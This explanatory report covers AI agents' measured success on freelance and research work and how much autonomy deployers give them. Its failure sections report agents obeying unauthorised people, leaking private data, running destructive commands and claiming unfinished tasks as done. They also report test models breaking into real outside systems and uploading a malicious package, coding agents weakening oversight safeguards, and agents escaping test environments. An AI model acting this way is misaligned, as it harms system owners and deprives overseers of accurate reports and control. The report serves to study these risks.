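The fastest measured progress on real jobs outside the AI companies is on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents projects that freelancers had been paid to do and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

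If reviewing these projects took about 27 percent of the time needed to do them, as in the GDPval study, then by the break-even rule a client would lose time by trying Opus 5.5 first but save time by trying Fable 5.2 first. Review might take a smaller share of the time on a long project, in which case trying either model first would save time.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and held them to a higher standard, the one it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center. Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

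A model can therefore earn more than 80 percent of the marks and still never produce work that an employer would accept from its staff without changes. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that must decide for itself when it has finished.

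### Failures when nobody steps in

Success rates don't measure how much damage failures do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which researchers, some of them playing attackers, interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and a command line. Some agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, revealed private information or ran destructive commands. Some also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead an owner who checked only the final message.

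More serious incidents happened during safety tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

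These models pursued the task they had been given, and their skill made the outcome worse. A passing score would not have revealed the problem, because the goal of the exercise was to break into a system.

OpenAI has also had problems with agents in its everyday work. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state's attorney general said, its agents had escaped testing environments.

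### Whether permission has followed reliability

People seem to give agents more freedom gradually, as they see them succeed. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and the number of approvals people skip depends on their own experience with the product, which has little to do with its benchmark scores.

On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. If permission depended only on reliability, people would be more involved in complex tasks, where agents make more mistakes. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, so convenience apparently affects permission too. It also suggests that experienced users may bring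 more of the complex work.

Most users of the API limit the harm a mistake could cause. About 80 percent of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing whether a person reviewed it later. Such limits can also fail, as they did in the break-ins during tests, when companies gave the models wide freedom because they wrongly believed the test environments were isolated.

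A company can also withdraw permission, as OpenAI did after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI took these steps because of one serious incident, even though agents were succeeding at more of its researchers' tasks than at the start of the year.

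On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In this case, a gain in capability led the company to let a model do less. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59 percent, and more work on other, less restricted models offset about 85 percent of the drop.
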